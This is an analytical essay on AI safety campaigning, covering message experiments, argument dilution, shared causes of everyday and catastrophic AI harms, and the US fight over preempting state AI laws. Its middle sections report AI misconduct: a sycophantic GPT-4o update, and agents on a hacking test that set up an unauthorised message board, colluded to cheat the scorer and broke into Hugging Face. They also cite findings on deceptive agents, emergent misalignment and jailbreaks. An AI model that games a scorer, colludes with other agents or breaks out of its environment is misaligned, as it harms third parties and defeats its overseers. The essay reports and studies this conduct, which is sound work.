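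Events outside the laboratory fit the British ranking. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares a London protest in February 2026 by PauseAI, an international group that campaigns on extinction, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. About 300 people attended the protest, PauseAI's largest ever. More than 1,800 signed the petition, and the data centre did not go ahead. But signing a petition takes much less effort than attending a protest, and the townspeople had a particular building to oppose and local officials who could stop it. It is also unclear how far they would go to support other AI rules since, as the founder says, they were protesting about water, electricity bills and noise, not AI in the abstract.

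Signing a petition is also only one kind of action, and different messages can work best for different kinds. Sinclair et al. (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, tested 17 interventions on 7,624 people. Those that stressed social relevance did most to make people share news articles and petitions. Those that got people to think about the future worked best for driving less, eating less meat, donating and volunteering. If AI is similar, a trial that measures only petitions could favour the wrong message for recruiting volunteers. The study also counts somewhat against the idea that only present harms can move people, since thinking about the future moved them on climate change.

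Several of these researchers have a stake in the answer. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants more public pressure for AI regulation, and their paper recommends the strategy it tests. The Lab told donors that its evidence would be for AI safety campaigners to use immediately, and its founder, James Özden, had worked extensively with the protest group Extinction Rebellion. Their bias may not be the obvious one, though. Trippenbach and colleagues say in a footnote that warnings of mortal danger had moved them to act, so the ranking went against the message that had persuaded them.

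### Giving a catastrophe a victim

If a message's rank depends on how concrete the harm feels, making a catastrophe more concrete should raise its rank. An experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia tested whether concreteness increases concern, though not whether it leads to action. Each participant read one short story about an AI risk: biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or the design of chemical weapons. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other described the scale of the problem with statistics. Every kind of story made people more concerned, but the victim stories did so significantly more. Participants also found the victim stories more vivid, and in a statistical analysis this vividness accounted for their larger effect.

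The most compelling of the four stories was about the victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was also the only hypothetical one, as the others came from news reports. So a catastrophic risk can be more compelling than everyday harms when a writer gives it a victim, even an invented one. This conflicts with any claim that the public cannot engage with catastrophe, but a nerve agent that kills one person is far from extinction, which would leave no bystander to tell the story. The stories also differed in much besides the type of risk, so their ranking is weak evidence about which type is more compelling.

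Making a danger feel close does not guarantee that people will support a policy against it. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps people write a story about their own lives in which some remote event has occurred. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the event was a cut in US research funding that left the participant waiting 14 months for a specialist. In another, with 894 people, it was a cyberattack on satellites. Co-writing made the risk feel closer than reading an expert's story on the same subject did, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second (a standard deviation is the typical spread of people's answers). But support for the related policy rose by only 0.16 for research funding, compared with 0.54 for satellites.

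Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger change on satellite security because it is a less polarising subject. In the research-funding experiment, opinions changed mostly among people who knew little about the issue. Campaigners can take some hope from both points, because catastrophic risk is still unfamiliar to many people and not yet firmly partisan. If it became partisan, a vivid story might help the campaign less. However, neither subject was an AI risk, and the experiments measured opinions, not actions.

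### Audiences who came to listen

Messages about extinction do better with audiences who have chosen to hear about it than with most people in message tests, who spend a few minutes on a subject they did not choose. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard talk in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

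Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose answers Kestin and Soares could match, the median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Newcomers' answers moved the most. Most people (61%) gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised theirs and six lowered theirs.

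| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

None of the newcomers lowered their estimates, as some should have if reminders of death made everyone defensive. But people who fear the subject are unlikely to attend a talk with that title. Before it began, 93% of the 89 already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll that used the same wording. The survey had no control group. Only about half of the roughly 180 people present gave before and after answers that could be matched, and some may have given the answers they thought the speaker,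 one of the two researchers, wanted. The researchers also didn't ask anyone to do anything, so the survey is evidence that an hour of argument can change a willing audience's beliefs, but not that it can move them to act.

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares argues that delivery matters a great deal. Listeners notice a speaker's embarrassment, he says, and they take the threat more seriously when the speaker treats it as obvious and widely recognised. Soares applies this to people who work in AI policy as well. The American and British tests could not have detected this effect because they used written messages. It would be fairly easy to test by having the same speaker deliver one script twice, once with embarrassment and once with confidence.

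Legislators may also respond differently from the general public. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* otherwise argues against starting with extinction, but it reports that a team of three at ControlAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians from different parties to publicly support AI safety measures. Parliamentarians are used to weighing unlikely disasters, and a meeting gives a campaigner time to answer objections. But publicly supporting a measure is much easier than voting for a law that industry opposes, and there was no comparison group of legislators who heard about chatbots and children instead. The result still matters for bundling, because an organisation can talk about extinction in private meetings and about children on a leaflet, without ever needing to put both in one message.

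### Adding and averaging

These tests can't settle whether a single message should include both everyday harms and catastrophic risks. Trippenbach and colleagues made their messages compete, Social Change Lab compared one harm with another, and even Hoes and Gilardi had no group that read about both kinds of harm. Predicting how a combined message would perform from these results requires knowing how people combine arguments, and campaigners who assume that two good arguments must be better than one are already assuming an answer to that question.

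Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how people combine several arguments into one judgement. Suppose a listener rates three arguments for regulating AI at 9, 8 and 3 out of 10. If the listener adds the ratings, all three arguments together score 20 and the best two score 17, so the campaigner should use all three. If the listener averages the ratings, all three score 6.7 and the best two score 8.5, so the campaigner should drop the weakest. When listeners average, an argument that favours the campaign can hurt it if it is weaker than the others.

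Norman Anderson (1965), in *Averaging versus Adding as a Stimulus-Combination Rule in Impression Formation*, tested the two rules on judgements of people. Students read lists of adjectives and rated how much they would like the person described. They liked someone with two very favourable traits more than someone with those traits plus two mildly favourable ones, as averaging predicts. But they also liked someone with four very favourable traits more than someone with two, which a simple average cannot explain.

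Anderson solved this by including a person's initial opinion in the average. If this opinion is *s*₀ and counts as much as one argument, a listener's opinion after *n* arguments is (*s*₀ + *s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ) / (*n* + 1). A sceptic might start at 2. The table applies each rule to the first two arguments, then with each of two possible third arguments added. Its last row covers a listener who considers only the best argument.

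| How the listener combines arguments | 9 and 8 | 9, 8 and 3 | 9, 8 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds | 17 | 20 | 24 |
| Averages | 8.5 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Averages, starting from an opinion of 2 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Takes the best one | 9 | 9 | 9 |

In Anderson's version of the model, a further argument helps if it is rated higher than the listener's opinion so far. That opinion stands at 6.3 after two arguments, so an argument rated 7 would help and one rated 3 would not. Whether bundling helps therefore depends on how the audience rates the second harm, which can change with events.

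Later work found dilution even when the extra material was irrelevant. In *The Dilution Effect* (1981), Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Richard Lemley asked people to make predictions about a person from an informative fact, and found that adding irrelevant facts made the predictions less extreme. In *Accountability: A Social Magnifier of the Dilution Effect* (1989), Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger found that the effect was stronger in people who expected to have to justify their judgement, because they tried to use everything they had been given. This is discouraging for anyone preparing a long briefing for legislators, who often have to justify their judgements.

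Presenters do not seem to expect that adding a minor item to a package can weaken the whole. In *The Presenter's Paradox*, Kimberlee Weaver, Stephen Garcia and Norbert Schwarz (2012) asked some people to choose a package to offer to buyers, and others to say what they would pay for one. Presenters overwhelmingly preferred to add a free song download to a music player and its cover, but buyers offered about $242 for the player and cover and about $177 when the package also contained the song. They found the same pattern with penalties. People choosing a punishment for littering thought that a $750 fine with two hours of community service was harsher than the fine alone, while people who evaluated only one of the punishments judged the fine alone to be harsher. A campaigner writing a leaflet can likewise compare drafts with and without an extra argument, but readers see only one version. Campaigners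 may therefore combine arguments more often than they should, and feel confident in doing so.

In a message that combines everyday and catastrophic AI harms, the weaker part depends on what the audience is judging. Niro Sivanathan and Hemant Kakkar (2017) found in *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertisements* that people who read about a drug's serious side effects together with minor ones thought the drug less dangerous than people who read about the serious ones alone. If readers judge AI by how bad its effects could be, everyday harms such as biased hiring tools might dilute the threat of extinction in the same way. If they judge by how plausible the harms are, the threat of extinction might dilute the everyday harms.

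How much thought people give a message also matters. In *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo (1984) gave students three or nine arguments for a change in university policy, some strong and some weak. Students whom the change would not affect were more convinced by nine arguments than by three, whether the arguments were strong or weak. Students whom it would affect became more favourable when the extra arguments were strong and less favourable when they were weak. So someone scrolling past a long list of AI's dangers may take its length as a sign that the concern is justified, while a parent or committee clerk who reads it closely will notice the item they don't believe.

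All of these experiments measured opinions, and people may decide whether to act in a different way. One good reason may be enough for someone to sign a petition, even if they find its arguments unconvincing on average. For example, suppose a worker rates an argument about jobs at 9 and one about extinction at 1, a programmer rates them at 2 and 9, and each signs only at a rating of 8 or more. A petition that makes either argument alone gets one signature. A petition that makes both gets two signatures if people act on the argument they rate highest, but none if they average their ratings, because the averages are 5 and 5.5.

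Much of the case for bundling assumes that people will respond to a combined message if any part of it appeals strongly to them. Seismic's data could show how large the gain would be if they do. Market researchers often use MaxDiff scores to find the pair of messages that gives the most people at least one strong appeal. This method would count the people whom the extinction message reaches and the jobs message does not, which an average score does not show. It could not detect whether one message dilutes the other, because no respondent saw two messages combined.

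### The nearest thing to a combined test

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes tests of a script that combined everyday AI harms with catastrophic risks. In two rounds of focus groups, in July and August 2026, conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each passage. The script began with current problems such as jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy, then moved on to emerging problems and possible catastrophes. It ended with six policies, including federal testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Engagious chose this order because it expected present concerns to lend credibility to catastrophic ones.

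In July this did not work as they had hoped. The script backed up its warnings of catastrophe by citing similar ones from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Starting with everyday harms was evidently not enough to make the catastrophe believable. Before the August round, the full story of the Hugging Face break-in came out, and Engagious used it in the script in place of the executives' warnings. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. They took seriously what July participants had regarded as conjecture, and the story reminded them of films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*.

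This is roughly what Trippenbach and colleagues' explanation of *The Day After* would predict, and it suggests that an incident did more to connect the two halves than the order of the script. But Engagious also made other changes that could have contributed. The August script acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may be why people mentioned films. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which participants did not believe of themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. Focus groups are small, and participants hear one another's reactions. Everyone in a round also heard the same script, so the results don't show how the same people would have responded to the everyday half alone.

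In the July results, participants supported the six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks, even though several of the policies, such as tests of advanced systems and export controls on chips, are mainly measures against catastrophe. A campaign that wants approval for a list of policies may therefore lose nothing by leaving catastrophe out. Talking about catastrophe might still lead people to give those policies more of the priority that Wiblin says is missing, but the dial tests did not measure priority. Conservatives accepted regulation only grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general, and some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently.

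Advocates of bundling also cite the climate movement. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits the movement with making a global problem tangible by tying long-term risk to immediate harms such as traffic pollution. The example is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the movement would have done worse by keeping the two apart.

A randomised trial could make that comparison for AI. In its simplest form, one group would read nothing about AI's dangers, a second would read about an everyday harm, a third about a catastrophe, and a fourth about both, in texts of the same length. Campaigners would need to know whether the combined text does better than the more effective of the two single texts, because almost any text in these studies does better than no message.

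Two more groups would make the answer easier to interpret. One would read about the catastrophe first and the everyday harm second, to test whether the order Engagious used matters. The other would read about two everyday harms. If that text did as well as the combined one, the benefit would come from having a second argument rather than from the catastrophe. Researchers would also have to decide which catastrophe to use, since a story about a real break-in and a warning of extinction have very different chances of persuading people.

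Participants should be able to sign a petition for rules on children's chatbots, a separate petition for rules on frontier developers, or both. Some weeks later, the researchers could ask whether they had written to a representative. Separate petitions would test Trippenbach and colleagues' hope, untested in existing trials, that people who come to the subject through an everyday harm will go on to demand measures against catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that a campaign might instead stall at something shallow, such as age limits for chatbots.

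The trial would have to be larger than Social Change Lab's. If a quarter of people sign after reading the better single text, detecting a rise to 30% takes about 1,250 people in each group, or 7,500 for all six. Detecting whether the two halves strengthen or weaken each other, beyond their separate effects, takes about twice as many people per group for an effect of the same size. In its proposal on Manifund, the Lab budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 participants. The 1,600 may have been for one country or for Britain and America together, so recruiting 7,500 people at that price would cost about $31,000 to $62,000.

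## Do everyday harms and catastrophes share causes and remedies?

A large enough trial could show whether a combined message moves people, but a message can persuade people without being a good argument. If everyday harms and catastrophes have nothing to do with each other, a campaign that joins them is using one to sell the other, and its opponents can fairly say so. If the two are connected, someone who starts out worried about chatbots and ends up worried about loss of control has learned something. The case for a connection has three premises and a conclusion:

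1. The same companies cause both kinds of harm.
2. Both kinds come from releasing systems whose behaviour the developers cannot reliably predict or control.
3. The same tools reduce both kinds.
4. So one agenda serves both.

The argument for combining everyday harms with catastrophic risks depends mostly on the claim that the same tools work on both. A common cause matters mainly because it is a reason to expect a common remedy. A car maker may sell cars with faulty brakes and also pollute a river, but few people would want one inspector to handle both. Even a common remedy is not enough, since courts award damages for both botched surgery and car crashes, yet patients and motorists do not campaign together. The argument holds only if the shared tools include the ones that matter most for each kind of harm.

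Whether the premises hold depends on the harms considered. A reasonable test includes two everyday harms and two on the catastrophic side. The everyday harms are a chatbot that encourages a user to self-harm and a hiring tool that marks down applicants from one group. The other two are somebody using AI to design a biological weapon and an agent breaking out of its test environment, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

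### The same companies

OpenAI is responsible for both the chatbot harms and the breakout, or is at least being sued over both. In October 2026 eight states sued the company over harm to children and dangerous advice to adults (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). California sued over the Hugging Face breakout a month later. OpenAI's spokesman told Boone that California was singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. That is awkward for OpenAI, but it supports the premise that the harms share causes.

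Frontier developers also make the models most likely to help with a weapon, although a determined group could instead use a model that anyone can download, or specialised biology software from a university. Frontier developers have the least to do with the hiring tool, because an employer usually buys it from a specialist vendor and decides how to use the scores. A frontier developer may supply the underlying model, but the discrimination mostly comes from the vendor's data and the employer's choices.

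Six days before the pause letter appeared, Deogin (2023) defended a broader version of the premise in *We are fighting a shared battle*. Deogin argued that every kind of AI harm comes from the power of a few unaccountable companies, chiefly OpenAI and DeepMind, to make decisions that affect everyone else. If today's AI is only a "stochastic parrot", those companies are using the promise of superintelligence to cover for the damage they do now. If superintelligence is close, they are risking everyone's lives. In either case, both camps gain from slowing research, deflating hype and scrutinizing the companies more. Deogin did not ask the camps to merge or to drop their own projects. The essay cited solar geoengineering, which a much smaller coalition had held back for at least a decade.

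Concentrated power helps explain how a company can release a chatbot over its own testers' doubts. It explains much less about a small vendor's hiring software, or about a bioweapon whose maker may have no power except what the model provides. A commenter under the post also objected that the right response depends on the size of the danger. If superintelligence is nowhere near, the benefits of commercial AI may outweigh its harms, much as a wind farm may be worth some damage to wildlife. Deogin replied that the post was for people who already thought the risks too high. But people who agree on that can still want very different remedies. One may accept continued research under strict rules on hiring software, while another wants the research to stop.

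### The same loss of control

The chatbot is the clearest support for the premise about unpredictable systems. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and found that it had begun to flatter users, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the cause. Developers train a chatbot partly by having it write many answers, scoring them with several "reward signals", and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the new signal, along with other changes, weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers felt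 its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead. It withdrew the update within days.

The Hugging Face break-in also began with AI agents pursuing a test score. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk. OpenAI was running its agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym. One agent concluded that it could not solve its task legitimately and set up an unauthorised message board, which about 1,200 agents used to help one another cheat. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. In their written reasoning, the motive they gave most often was to learn how the test's scorer worked so they could trick it.

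In both cases the system pursued something measurable, a user's approval or a passing mark, at the expense of what the developer wanted. The parallel is inexact because OpenAI traced the flattery to the model's training, while the inquiry into the break-in covered what the agents did and not how training had produced it. More generally, METR (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. It knew of no agent outside artificial scenarios that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. On this evidence, the break-in has more in common with the flattery than with the kind of AI takeover that people fear could cause extinction.

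The premise still needs rewording. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an internal model, so the harm came from running a system rather than releasing it. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable" and blames poor security. OpenAI's staff had likewise been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time before the update. In both cases the company knew what kind of failure to expect, but not when or in what form it would appear, and went ahead anyway. This is a better premise for a regulator, because nobody can fairly blame a company for something it could not foresee.

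The hiring tool does not fit even the reworded version, because it may work exactly as its makers intended. If a vendor trains it to predict which applicants a firm would have hired in the past, it will predictably reproduce the firm's old prejudices. The bioweapon case is different again, because the user wants the harm and the model helps cause it. The failure there is in the model's training to refuse such requests, which users can often get around with tricks known as jailbreaks.

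Those failed refusals link bioweapons to some everyday harms. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected harmful answers from jailbroken models and calculated how much each parameter, one of the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, contributed to them. They then set the most important parameters to zero, except those that mattered for harmless tasks. Zeroing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion, greatly reduced harmful answers and did little damage to most other abilities. When they chose the parameters using only requests for malware, the model also produced less hate speech and fewer instructions for physical harm. They had excluded requests that fit two categories, so such requests can't explain this result.

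The experiment covers answers that a user asks for, such as instructions for suicide or for making a pathogen, but not biased scores or an agent's unrequested break-in. The harmful parameters were easy to separate mainly in models that had already been through safety training, so that training may have created part of the common mechanism. The models were also small, with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

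Research on *emergent misalignment* suggests a broader link. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts a 2025 finding that models trained on computer code with security flaws began to give malicious advice and act deceptively on unrelated subjects. This did not happen when the training examples presented the same code as teaching material. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that four unrelated kinds of bad training data all drew on one pattern already inside the model. Blocking that pattern during training cut the rate of broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero.

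Everyday harms and catastrophic risks would share a cause in the strictest sense if one fault inside a model could produce both cruel advice and a bid for control. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that training on flawed code tends to produce models that seek control and violate privacy, while training on incorrect advice produces models that give harmful recommendations. That is close to a division between catastrophic and everyday harms. Researchers still dispute why narrow training has such broad effects. They also corrupted the models in these experiments on purpose, so the results are some way from explaining a real suicide or break-in.

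### Which remedies serve both

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field's main technical questions, such as how to make models harder to trick and how to find out what happens inside them, apply to present systems as much as future ones. The premise about tools is easy to accept when stated this generally. The table is more specific, and "Yes" in it means that the remedy could make the harm noticeably rarer or less severe.

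| Remedy | Chatbot encouraging self-harm | Biased hiring tool | AI-aided bioweapon design | Agent that breaks out | Kind of harm it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | Yes | Partly: results depend on the employer and the applicants | Yes | Partly: the test can be where the breakout happens | Both |
| Incident reporting | Yes | Little: rejected applicants seldom know the reason | Partly: attempts and near misses only | Yes | Both |
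| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, if it covers vendors' staff | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Liability | Yes | Yes | Little: damage may exceed the company's assets | Partly: small break-ins, not disasters | Mainly everyday |
| Age checks | Minors only | No | No | No | Everyday only |
| Bias audits | No | Yes | No | No | Everyday only |
| Limits on training | Little: existing models already do it | No | Yes, for more capable future models | Yes, for more capable future models | Catastrophic only |

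Pre-release testing is the best candidate for a tool that addresses both everyday harms and catastrophes, and companies already use it for both. OpenAI's 2025 release process checked how models answered questions about suicide and whether the most advanced ones could help with cyberattacks or bioweapons. Outsiders can also test for both. Fried and Mills (2026), in *AI safety gaps*, describe how Transluce, a non-profit in San Francisco, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. The models were less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide outright, but most would still help with a farewell note when the user was plainly in distress.

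But testing how a chatbot responds to suicidal users takes long conversations and knowledge of mental illness, while testing whether it can help someone make bioweapons takes biologists. Passing one test is almost no evidence that a model would pass the other. In April 2025, OpenAI had extensive tests for catastrophic risks and still released a model that flattered people, because nobody had written a test for flattery. A law that requires "testing" serves both agendas only if somebody makes sure it covers both kinds of harm.

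Incident reporting for everyday harms and for catastrophes can use more of the same tools. The Decoder reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, METR called for independent investigators with the power to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for earlier cases. A regulator with the same powers could find out how often a chatbot had encouraged self-harm before anyone heard of a death. It would learn little about the hiring tool, because rejected applicants see only their own rejections and the harm appears only in the statistics.

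Bias audits look at those statistics. Suppose a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. The women's pass rate is 60% of the men's (30/50), below the 80% threshold used as a warning sign in a long-standing American rule of thumb. This calculation is simple and useful, but it has no equivalent for a pathogen or an escaped AI agent.

Whistleblower protection covers the widest range of harms because staff usually see trouble of any kind before the public does. In general, remedies that address both everyday and catastrophic harms either change the model or reveal what the company knows about it. Those that address only one kind restrict who may use the product, check a single outcome, or prevent a future product from being built.

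Researchers who try to connect AI ethics and AI safety have so far neglected one of the more promising technical links, refusals that hold up under attack. These are the technical measure that most clearly connects bioweapons with everyday misuse. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 59 papers as bridging the two fields. About a quarter of them dealt with teaching models what people want, the part of training that went wrong in the flattering version of GPT-4o. None dealt with robustness to attack, the subject of a fifth of the papers confined to one field.

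### Child safety as a way in

The Transformer article on child safety, from late 2025, makes the practical case for a connection. It cites the finding that 90% of Americans wanted Congress to put protecting children from AI ahead of growth in the technology industry, and expresses the hope that rules written for children will lay the groundwork for wider ones. Its best example is California's Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act, which originally would have required developers to submit their products to a safety audit. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media, an American children's advocacy group that lobbied for the bill, compared this to testing a car seat before putting a child in it. Governor Newsom vetoed a weaker version.

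Weiss thinks that requiring companies to look for whatever harm their products might do would have benefits well beyond children. That is true only if the search is open-ended and not a fixed checklist. A crash test, for example, shows whether a car seat holds a child in place but would not reveal a toxic fabric. Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, similarly prefers regulating how companies build products to regulating particular harms, because rules on the process can catch risks that nobody has thought of yet. She also points out that adults are as vulnerable as children to a flattering chatbot.

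Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2024, welcomed the attention to children but worried about "a patchwork of different laws targeting different risks in different ways". Separate laws might place conflicting demands on companies and leave some risks uncovered. Brundage would prefer federal rules that make frontier companies disclose their safety practices and submit to audits, with harm to children as one of the risks covered. This argument for combining the agendas doesn't depend on publicity. It applies to harms that an audit of a frontier company can cover, which include those from the chatbot but not those from another firm's hiring tool.

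Some child-safety measures would help only children, such as the article's example of a ban on offering them chatbots designed to create emotional attachment. Common Sense Media also strongly supports age checks, which Weiss calls the linchpin of most regulation concerning children. But identifying a child's age helps only if the product then protects them. In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published on Common Sense Media's site, rated the new teenage version an unacceptable risk after more than 4,000 test prompts. Testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to parents, and the parents' side received no alert. OpenAI had identified the teenagers, but the model and its safeguards still failed them. A duty to fix the model and safeguards would help adults too.

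### Choosing harms by their link

Some campaigners against extinction think that even a partial connection between everyday harms and catastrophes is a poor reason to campaign on them together. In *Joseph Miller's Quick takes*, posted on LessWrong, an online forum where many people worry about superintelligence, the director of PauseAI's British branch announced that its February 2026 protest would be held with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned mainly with current harms. A commenter objected that the movement's main problem was getting people to understand that companies are trying to build something more capable than any human, that nobody knows how to control its motives, and that competition makes it hard for anyone to slow down alone. The commenter argued that listeners tend to picture a better chatbot instead, and that talk of present harms with no link to the central alignment problem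 encourages this and so distracts more than it helps.

The commenter would think differently if feasible policies that would do enough already existed and needed only a large coalition. But the policies the commenter thinks would help are drastic, such as banning individuals from owning more than eight of the specialised chips that run AI, or agreeing an international pause with China. Politicians will consider these only if they have a fairly accurate picture of the danger. These policies belong in the table's row for limits on training, where the two agendas have least in common. Someone who expects audits and incident reports to prevent a good deal of harm has much more reason to work with people worried about chatbots. So the disagreement over bundling is partly about how drastic the remedy must be.

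The objection still allows that some present harms are linked to catastrophic risks. The flattery episode is an example, because a company that cannot stop a chatbot from telling people what they want to hear has not shown that it could control something much more capable. According to the California complaint described by Boone, OpenAI's own research found that models become harder to supervise as their abilities grow. Water use at data centres has no such link. Yet Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reports that it was among the concerns marchers raised most often at the joint protest, and environmental harm was the message that moved British readers most in Social Change Lab's trial. People may learn least about catastrophe from the harms that recruit the most supporters. Harm to children is unusual because it both recruits people and helps them understand catastrophic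 risks, at least in America.

A campaign that wanted a sound argument could therefore link the chatbot to the breakout with some confidence, link it to bioweapons because refusals and testing help with both, and leave out the hiring tool. It could also include some other harms on the basis of scale. *What Is AI Safety?* points out that certain catastrophes, such as AI permanently depriving people of political power by undermining democracy, are scaled-up versions of social harms that researchers already study. Deepfakes in elections might qualify on that basis, but biased hiring would qualify only if it became very widespread.

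Choosing harms this way could lead the safety movement to take up children's chatbots and drop biased software. Discrimination was at the centre of the ethics camp's work in 2023, so dropping it would confirm the suspicion that the movement cares about present victims only when they help its case. The movement could still include discrimination as part of a bargain in which each side backs the other's demands without pretending that they are the same. Such a bargain doesn't need a common cause, but each side will want to know what it gets in return.

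## Coalitions and the fight over federal preemption

Allies such as parents, workers and civil-rights campaigners add to a safety group's numbers, and politicians already trust some of them. A Republican senator who ignores a researcher's views on loss of control may listen to a Christian family group, and a Democrat may listen to a union. A coalition can therefore win votes that none of its members could win alone.

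Broad coalitions also tend to make vague demands. A musicians' group and an alignment researcher can agree that AI companies need rules, but probably not on which rules. An opponent can split a coalition by giving one member what it wants and the others nothing. And if most members lean towards one party, politicians in the other may dismiss the whole cause.

The American fight over preemption is the longest test of these benefits and drawbacks. Preemption means that a federal law or policy overrides state laws on the same matter. The United States has few federal rules on AI, so most people who want AI regulated rely on the states. Preemption threatens state rules on chatbots, biased software and frontier models at once, so the people behind those rules can oppose it together without agreeing on anything else.

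### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans added a moratorium to their budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. On 21 May, 77 advocacy groups wrote to congressional leaders asking them to drop it. Common Sense Media (2025) led the letter with Encode Justice, one of the two groups behind the combined letter of October 2023, and with Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance, which campaign for children and young people. The groups warned that the moratorium would block state bills on sexualised AI companions, social media algorithms and whistleblower protection.

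Only whistleblower protection directly concerns frontier developers. Four campaigners spoke for the coalition in the announcement, and none mentioned a catastrophe. Adam Billen of Encode talked about victims, families' reliance on state governments, and Big Tech's skill at stalling Congress. So the groups campaigned together without combining their messages, and led with the harm that had the widest appeal.

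Other opponents of the moratorium, who had their own reasons, included consumer groups, unions, civil-rights groups, faith organisations, state legislators and state attorneys general, according to Hendrix (2025) in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*. Its main supporters were technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta, and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

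The Senate's version tied the ten-year moratorium to $500 million of new broadband funding, and any state that enforced its own AI rules would have lost access to that money, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Using a budget bill helped the moratorium's supporters because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat opposed the moratorium, four Republicans could defeat it.

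Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who championed the moratorium, tried to keep his party together by giving some of its doubters what they wanted. One was Marsha Blackburn, who represents Tennessee, the home of country music, and had long campaigned on children's online safety. In the last days of June, the two agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and to exempt state laws on children's online safety and on artists' rights over their own likeness, according to Particle's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Restore State Authority Over AI Regulation*.

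The deal lasted about a day. Blackburn decided the wording was too weak and would let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She then sponsored an amendment with Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Republican, to remove the moratorium altogether. The Senate passed it at about 4:30 in the morning on 1 July, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025), by a vote of 99 to 1. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the moratorium, and Cruz himself voted to remove it, as MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill* reports.

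That margin makes the coalition look stronger than it was. A day earlier, a shorter moratorium had looked likely to survive, but once the deal collapsed, senators who liked the moratorium gained nothing by voting for it. Blackburn said that Congress could not block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation" of its own on children's safety and online privacy, so she was not objecting to preemption itself. Many of the other opponents might have fought a federal override on any subject, because governors and attorneys general rarely like losing powers or money.

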